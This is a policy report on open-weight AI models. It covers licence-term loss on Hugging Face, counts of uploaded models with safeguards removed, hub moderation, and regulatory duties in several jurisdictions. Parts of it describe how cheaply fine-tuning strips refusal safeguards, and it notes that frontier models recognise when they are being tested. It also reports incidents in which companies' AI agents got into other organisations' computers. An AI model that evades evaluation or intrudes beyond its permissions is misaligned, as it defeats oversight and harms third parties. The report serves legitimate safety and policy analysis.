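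The researchers scanned the files in these chains and counted a licence as present if at least 90% of its text matched.

| Items with a permissive label | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

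The text was therefore missing from 95.8% of the models. The scan missed a few files in unusual places, but far too few to explain the result. The sample is a bigger concern, because it includes only models that declare their training data, which are 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. People who declare their data may also be more careful than average about licences, in which case the text is missing from an even higher share of all models. Jewitt and colleagues rightly don't speculate about this.

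Leaving out the licence text is not always a breach. A licence's conditions bind the people who receive a work, so a company that owns a model can publish it with only a licence label without breaking them. But people who then build on the model have no licence text to copy. A popular sentence-analysis model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has no licence text, and 907 applications in the sample depend on it. Because the 95.8% figure combines original models with derivatives, it measures how often licence text is missing and is a weaker measure of how often fine-tuners break the rules.

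It is fairer to count only cases where the original included the text and a notice. Of 58 links from such a dataset to a model trained on it, 16 kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. Even these figures may exaggerate the number of breaches, because a program that fetches a model from Hugging Face each time it runs does not itself distribute a copy, so the duty to pass on the notice may never arise.

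### Terms that disappear downstream

Some model licences are stricter, such as Meta's for Llama and Google's for Gemma, which forbid certain uses and require anyone who distributes the model to pass those terms on. In an earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to such terms when developers build models into applications. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and found 136,375 GitHub repositories that used at least one of them. By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application involved a licence conflict. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one.

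The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on which licence-compatibility rules are applied. Under the European Union's rules, the rate at the same stage is 3.2%, and under those from an earlier academic study it is 1.1%. The gap arises mainly because Jewitt and colleagues took AI-specific licences into account and read them as requiring an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. That reading is reasonable where the application contains the model, but a developer who puts an MIT licence on their own code is not necessarily claiming to relicense Llama. The figure is therefore better evidence that users of these applications seldom learn about the model's restrictions than that developers claim to relicense the models. In 86.4% of the conflicts, the developer could have avoided the conflict by choosing another licence for the application.

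Derivatives test fine-tuners more directly, because their makers do publish a modified copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used a snapshot of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees linking each derivative to its declared parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Parent and child had different licence labels in about 48,000 (15%) of 320,065 pairs.

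Most changes were broadly from company licences with restrictions towards standard open ones. When the researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, 84% of the changes followed that order. Gemma-licensed models most often became Apache or MIT models, although Google requires every recipient to get a copy of its terms. Models licensed for non-commercial use became models that anyone could supposedly sell.

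Some changes break no rule. A fine-tuner who starts from an Apache model, for example, may add stricter terms to their own version. But someone who relabels a non-commercial model as MIT is offering rights they probably never had. The other 85% of pairs kept the same label. That is far better than the record on licence texts, probably because copying a label takes one line.

### Ignorance, convenience or defiance

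People may drop a licence term because they don't know about it, because keeping it is a nuisance, or because they reject it. These reasons call for different policies. Better information would help the first group and better tools would help the second, but the third would respond only to a penalty or a block.

Ignorance surely explains part of this. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 32% specified a licence. But ignorance can't explain all of it, because organisations with legal departments did no better. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in their sample, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Only seven, or 1.5%, had both the licence text and a copyright notice. This comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because their lawyers may have decided that an owner didn't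 need to include either.

The evidence that convenience matters is stronger. On GitHub, developers customarily put a licence file at the top level of a project. Hugging Face asks uploaders to state the licence in the model card, the page that describes the model, and 97% of the models and datasets keep their licence information there. People seem to supply what the site asks for. The two sites have different users, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but there is no obvious reason why programmers would respect licences more on one site than on the other.

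Licence labels drift towards looser terms, whereas random mistakes would go in both directions. The drift could come from defiance, from a habit of choosing Apache for everything, or from a template that fills it in. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of enforcement, but that would fit uploaders who never think about restrictions as well as those who object to them.

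Labels and files alone aren't enough to tell these two uploaders apart. Someone would have to notify a large sample of uploaders about a missing term and see who fixed it, which none of these researchers did. One commercial case suggests how some might respond. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026), the Kimi licence requires large commercial users to give credit. An outside developer noticed the omission within hours, and a Cursor co-founder admitted it was a mistake. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised partnership, so there may have been no breach. Still, public exposure got an answer faster than a lawsuit could have. It would work less well on someone known only by a username, who has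 less reputation to lose.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Motives are clearer when an uploader advertises a model as "uncensored". Two studies counted language models on Hugging Face whose makers appeared to have removed safeguards on purpose.

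Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for words suggesting a model was uncensored, and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. This was less than half a percent of the models on the site. The count may be too high, because the search words included "roleplay", which also describes many harmless models. Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 prompts, nearly all of them plainly unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, so the labels were mostly accurate in this small group.

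The security company 10a Labs collected 17,727 candidate repositories for *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It had an AI model sort them but didn't check the model's accuracy against human judgement. The AI model classified 3,471 as original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 as compressed copies of such models. New originals appeared at about 89 a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when the work had become easier. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags for this kind of model in July 2026. The three counts used different search terms, so comparing them can't show a trend.

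Use is modest but not trivial. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single mainstream model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Treating the 43.1 million as a share of the 2.2 billion in the general download study would be misleading, because that study removed repeat downloads and Sokhansanj couldn't. Neither figure shows how many people downloaded the models.

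10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as a simpler way to install models on a home computer matured. The jump in the supply of models came months later, so ease of access seems to have mattered more than the number of models.

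Supply depends on a few accounts here too. By Sokhansanj's count, five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads and 20 served 85.8%. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had removed safeguards themselves, and 61% of these published just one such model. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three appears to target models without safeguards deliberately, since it selects models by words associated with missing safeguards. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and only 364 of them were in the count. Its owner appears to run a general conversion service, so a rule to skip certain models would affect little of its work.

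10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce availability, because others have already copied it. This is probably right for popular models, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but they were very unevenly spread. One maker's 192 models had about 1,800 copies between them, so many other models must have had few or none. The account that selected models by keyword has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says that copies survive elsewhere but gives no count of them, and it does not report whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

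Companies that run models for customers have mostly avoided offering such models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. One exception is Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models and commissioned one designed to refuse very little. Community accounts made 73 repackaged versions of it.

### What Hugging Face asks of uploaders

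Hugging Face already requires uploaders to take steps, before they upload anything, to reduce the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders who disagree can complain by email. Under the August 2022 version of the policy, which Gorwa and Veale examined, staff could also consider where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it. None of the studies here measures how many uploaders take the required steps.

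A security company automatically scans models on the hub for malicious code, and users can see the result before they download, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator. For other harms, Hugging Face has often waited for complaints. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but that many models without safeguards remained. Nvidia has announced that it is buying Hugging Face, which would give the hub a much richer owner with more to lose from such reports.

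The weakest checks on record are in Spaces, small applications that people use on Hugging Face through a web browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine highly ranked Spaces for editing images, and seven undressed a woman in a photograph on request. In a letter for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cited the group's wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, which found that only 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked users' requests. The Spaces' makers could have added filters, so these figures directly measure how rarely people add safeguards when nobody requires them to.

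According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a gap but reportedly said that filtering requests or results across the whole site was not technically possible. A week after its report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The prototype shows that Hugging Face could find many of the offending Spaces without waiting for a senator or journalist to point them out. It does not refute the company's claim, because testing an application once is easier than filtering every request and result.

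Some developers gate their models, which means users must log in and request access before downloading. Gating lets developers keep a record of who has the model, and many users evidently tolerate it. Sokhansanj points out that copies posted by other people don't necessarily have the same restriction, so anyone who wants to avoid the gate can look for an ungated copy.

The published evidence on takedowns probably makes uploaders look more defiant than they are. 404 Media reported that users re-uploaded thousands of models that Civitai had banned, and reporters and researchers could count them. Uploaders who accept a removal may be common, but they leave nothing to count, so the studies would miss them.

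### Does a missing licence file predict a missing safeguard?

Whether developers take a minute to copy a licence file is a poor predictor of whether they will take a day to test a model. The full licence text is missing from 97% of models, including those of the most cautious developers. Google and Microsoft omit licence texts from most of what they publish, although both employ large safety teams. A dataset that Anthropic published to help train models to be helpful and harmless also lacks a full licence text.

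The incentives also differ. Courts have occasionally enforced open-source licences for ordinary software, and a French court awarded substantial damages in one case in 2024. But none of these studies reports a lawsuit against anyone for leaving a licence file out of a model. The expected penalty is close to zero, so people skip even a trivial task. They would have more reason to comply with a safety duty if a regulator enforced it, or if a hub refused uploads that didn't meet it.

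Model cards are a better guide to how people would respond to a requirement. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of all models and for almost every model that belonged to a family. But a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If a hub required a safety statement with each upload, most people would probably supply one, and many would let software write it. This would be the kind of minimal compliance that the age-signal laws produced. The statements could still be useful if the software copied accurate warnings from the original model.

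How people respond would also depend on what they had to give up to comply with the duty. Someone who compresses models so that they run on laptops loses nothing by passing on the original's safety information. Someone who publishes a model because it refuses nothing could not keep the safeguards without abandoning the project. Ordinary fine-tuners are in between. They don't want to remove safeguards but may weaken them by accident, and they would have to run a test to find out. The licence studies are most relevant to this group, and they suggest that few would run the test unless the hub or their software automated most of it.

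Nobody seems to have checked directly whether the accounts that keep licence terms also keep safeguards, although Jewitt and colleagues and Sokhansanj have both published their data. The two datasets may overlap little, because the licence audit included only models with a declared training dataset and a working application on GitHub, and many models without safeguards probably have neither.

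## Legal duties on those who release, modify or host open weights

Most of the fine-tuners in these studies have no legal duty to test a model or keep its safeguards. AI safety laws apply mainly to companies that train the largest models and companies that run models for customers. Fine-tuners, hubs and users are subject to scattered rules, such as those on training data, illegal images and labelling AI output.

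The table shows the main duties and proposals as of December 2026. It leaves out general laws on fraud, hacking and copyright, which apply to everyone.

| Addressee | European Union | United States | Britain and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Copyright policy and training-data summary, plus safety duties for the largest models | State transparency and incident-reporting rules for the largest models | China: draft export licence for very large models |
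| Fine-tuner | The same duties, but only above a high computing threshold | California: disclosure of training data after a substantial change | Britain: offence of making image generators for child abuse material |
| Hub | Must act on notices of illegal content | California: limits on hosting generators that cannot label their output, from 2027 | Britain: offence of supplying such generators |
| Company running the model | Labelling duties and banned uses | Federal export orders and state chatbot laws | China: security assessment before public launch |
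| User | None under the AI Act for private use | Criminal law on illegal images | Britain: offence of possessing such generators |

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for the products that contain them. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market is its provider. Uploading the weights to a public hub counts as putting the model on the market, even for free.

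A provider has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that providers who publish their weights under an open-source licence are exempt from the first two. They also don't need to appoint a representative in Europe if they are based elsewhere. This division is sensible because anyone can study published weights, but the weights don't reveal what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright.

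Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The guidelines require a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and they exclude licences that forbid commercial use or make large users sign a separate agreement. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence and should qualify. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, probably doesn't, because companies that earn a lot by selling access to it need a separate agreement.

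No licence exempts a model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of systemic-risk models have all four basic duties and must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The exemption excludes these models because publishing the weights does not make a dangerous capability safer, and it makes mistakes harder to correct. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. According to the Act's preamble, this notice is especially important before an open-source release.

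### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of that computing power is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Take an invented model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

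6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens uses

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is 5,000 times too little. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, this fine-tune costs about $730. Reaching the threshold would cost about $3.6 million.

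Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. If a fine-tuner can't find or estimate that amount, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still about 80 times what the fine-tuner used. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold. A fine-tuner who did reach it with an ordinary model would have to document only the modification, but with a systemic-risk model they would take on the full safety duties.

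The amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification is dangerous. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and easily. Someone who does so for a few hundred dollars has no provider duties under the Act, while a company that spends millions teaching a model Finnish might have several. The compute threshold does spare thousands of hobbyists from paperwork that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could never check.

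Other European rules can apply to an inexpensive modification. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The ban clearly covers a website that digitally undresses people in photographs. Whether it covers a file of weights on a hub is less clear, because the Act treats a model as a component of a system, not a system in itself.

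The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats AI systems as products. A company that substantially modifies an AI system and sells it can be liable for injuries as if it were the manufacturer, however little computing power the modification took. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so it doesn't cover most hobbyists.

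### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

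On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Some requests dealt with safety and others with copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had not published a summary of their training data. These companies could include publishers of open weights, since the exemption does not remove the duty to publish that summary.

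The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got into other organisations' computers during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began. That is about one for each company that received a request.

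In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could obey such an order within hours by switching off a model on its own servers. A publisher of open weights could delete its official copies and stop offering the model in Europe. But the order would be addressed to the provider, and an unrelated person who had uploaded another copy would not be a provider.

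### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority had already acted against an open-weight developer under a different law. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company answered the authority's questions by denying that European law applied. By then, Apple and Google had removed the DeepSeek app from their Italian stores. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, reports that Italy banned the app within 72 hours, while anyone could still download DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face.

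Italy's action against DeepSeek did not test whether Europe can enforce its rules on a file that anyone can copy, though CEPS presents it as evidence that Europe cannot. Italy acted under privacy law because the app sent people's conversations to DeepSeek. Someone who runs the weights on a computer in Milan sends the company nothing, so Italy had no reason to cover them in a privacy order. The regulator did not tell Hugging Face to remove the files, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had.

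The case does show that a foreign company without an Italian office can still lose its Italian app users quickly when its app depends on two American stores. Hugging Face similarly stands between foreign developers and European users, and CEPS recommends giving such platforms legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to deal with notices of illegal content, so CEPS exaggerates slightly when it describes Hugging Face as having no regulatory mandate. But Hugging Face has no general duty under European law to check whether a model is safe before distributing it.

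### American export controls on models

The United States issued its first export rule for model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, following the usual principle that export controls do not cover published information. The government had refused to apply that principle to encryption in the 1990s. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

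On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. ComplexDiscovery notes that the order is voluntary and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence anyway. Anthropic needed one before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, including for Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

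Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the order the first US export control on an AI model instead of on chips. They oppose it, but the department had already reversed it for Fable 5 when their article appeared on 1 July. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen, listed the withdrawal of the controls among the news of 6 July.

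The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic ran both models on servers under its control. Z.ai has no such control over GLM-5.2, which it released the day after the order and advertised as a model that no border could cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the US government. Z.ai must have finished most of the work long before, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing. But the order gave foreign companies a new reason to prefer weights they could keep.

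### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The dispute over open weights became public in July. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and came close to the best American models in independent tests. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

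Moonshot had denied distillation the day before and credited its own design. ComplexDiscovery reports that several researchers also doubted that Fable had been public long enough for copying on the alleged scale.

By then, policymakers in Washington were discussing measures that could effectively ban Americans from using Chinese open models, as Senator Josh Hawley had proposed earlier, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Nearly 200 startup founders and companies wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a ban. Two days later Nvidia published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, which had 25 signatories at first and 77 within days. OpenAI and Google signed, but Anthropic did not. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable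 models, open or closed.

Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face that same day. Three days earlier, Uren had written that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By the end of July the government had only made threats, and no American ban on downloading Chinese weights is known to have followed.

A hub's duties would depend heavily on which measure was used. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself stop anyone from downloading K3. Under sanctions, Hugging Face might have to close Moonshot's account, as GitHub closed the accounts of Tornado Cash developers. It would also have to decide what to do about copies that other people had uploaded.

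### State laws and the bills in Congress

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety report when they deploy a model, which includes publishing its weights, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open source.

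SB 53 may cover fine-tuners more easily than the AI Act does, because it adds the computing power used for later modifications to that used for the original training. On one reading, anyone who fine-tunes a published model already above the law's computing threshold becomes the developer of a frontier model, even if the change costs $50. The duty to write a risk plan would still apply only to very large companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser list similar laws in New York, where the law takes effect in 2027, and Illinois, where a bill passed in May 2026.

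California also has two narrower laws that apply to those who modify or host models. AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, to publish a summary of its training data. It expressly covers fine-tunes that materially change what a system does, and it has no computing threshold. From January 2027, AB 853 will forbid sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly distributing a generative AI system that does not put the required origin labels in its output. Because the ban covers only knowing distribution, a site may be able to avoid it by not checking.

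In early December, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison does not single out open weights, but the bills' methods would affect open and hosted models differently.

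Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This would give the government its strongest control over open weights, because the review would happen while the developer still had the only copy. Slow approval would hurt an open developer more than a closed one, because an open developer could not offer a partial release and tighten the safeguards later. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

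The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Such an order would stop a hosted model or an unpublished open one, but could do little about weights already in circulation. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Publishers of open-weight models would need to know whether this liability covered derivatives made by others.

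The FRONTIER Act would impose the lightest duties of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, with duties that increased with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It was meant to replace differing state rules with national ones. Obernolte called it a law for the largest developers, so few fine-tuners would have had much to do under it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place.

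### Britain's offence and China's draft controls

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, targets image generators by purpose rather than size. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply one "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A general image model does not qualify just because somebody could misuse it, but an adapter of any size trained for this purpose does. The police would not have to show that a suspect had produced any images. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check models for this ability, because developers and charities that ran such tests risked breaking the law on abuse images.

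Possession is the important part of the offence for open weights. The AI Act does not apply to a private person with a file on a laptop, but British police could arrest that person if they found the file, usually through some other investigation.

China was considering limits on its own companies' exports. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would be banned or require a licence. Consultation closed on 15 November. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need an export licence.

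The draft restricts open weights much less than the July reports suggested. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that future open-source releases would get licences automatically, almost as soon as the developer filed. The controls would therefore not apply to Kimi K3, because Moonshot has already published it. A successor of the same size would need a filing, which is little more than the email that American encryption developers used to send.

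The ministry could later make the automatic licences harder to get without writing a new law. Some releases would presumably get no licence, because the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. Access through a website or an API would stay outside the controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Beijing tightened the licensing rules, Chinese companies would have a reason to sell access to their best models instead of publishing them.

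Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. An open-source licence allows use in any country, so a cautious developer might register a new release, although the notice does not mention open-source releases.

### Duties that authorities have enforced

The clearest enforcement cases involve companies that run models for other people. Italy acted against DeepSeek's app, and the United States acted against two models on Anthropic's servers. China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. By Graylin and Rosenwasser's count, companies had registered more than 700 large models by the end of 2025.

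The European Commission has demanded information, but it is not known to have issued a fine or ordered a recall under the rules for general-purpose models. There is also no known penalty under SB 53, and no known case of a government punishing someone under an AI law for publishing, fine-tuning or hosting open weights. Several of these laws are too new for the absence of penalties to mean much. In December 2026, the Commission's powers were four months old, and the European ban on abusive image systems had been in force for three days.

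Authorities have prosecuted users under older laws. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene pictures of children and sending some to a boy. A judge later dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court has protected the possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the charges of producing and sending the pictures go ahead.

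## The argument that safety duties on open weights cannot be enforced

Some commentators think government restrictions on open weights would achieve little. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes one of them, the AI reporter Tony Peng. Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files.

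Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes a similar case against export controls, arguing that they work best on bulky equipment that governments can find. A quantum computer, for example, needs special refrigerators and shielding, but model weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already on computers in many countries.

Neither writer was discussing a safety duty, such as testing a model before release or keeping its safeguards. To show that such a duty cannot be enforced, the argument needs five premises:

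1. Nobody can recall weights after publication.
2. People who download a model can remove the safeguards that the law required.
3. Someone outside the law's reach will supply a version that doesn't comply.
4. The people responsible are too many, too anonymous or too poor to penalise.
5. If a non-compliant version stays available, the duty has failed.

The first four claims are factual. The fifth is a judgement about what counts as failure, and without it the other four show only that enforcement would be incomplete.

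### Recalling a published model

Both sides of the policy debate accept that nobody can recall published weights. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 industry letter against restrictions, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 review of technical safeguards, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after learning from outside testers that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

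But a duty can apply before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A regulator could require the same steps of any developer in its jurisdiction.

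Testing before release has its own weakness, because testers must predict what people will do with the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Governments are also unprepared to act on a bad result. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise withholding the weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear procedure exists for deciding when to do so. These problems make the duty harder to carry out well, but a check before release is more valuable because released weights cannot be recalled.

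### Removing the safeguards

Anyone who has the weights can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model. Safeguards trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the model's parameters) can undo the leading methods for making a model refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers often report that their stronger defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars.

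Developers have had more success keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In one project described in the review, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, which then resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper both worked on this method, so attacks by other teams would be better evidence.

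Filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It may not suit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, perhaps because of how the company did it. A model that knows nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a textbook or scientific paper. Nobody seems to have tested how much worse such a model would do on a long, realistic task than one with the knowledge built in. Developers could also train dangerous abilities into a separate module and leave it out of the release, but Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

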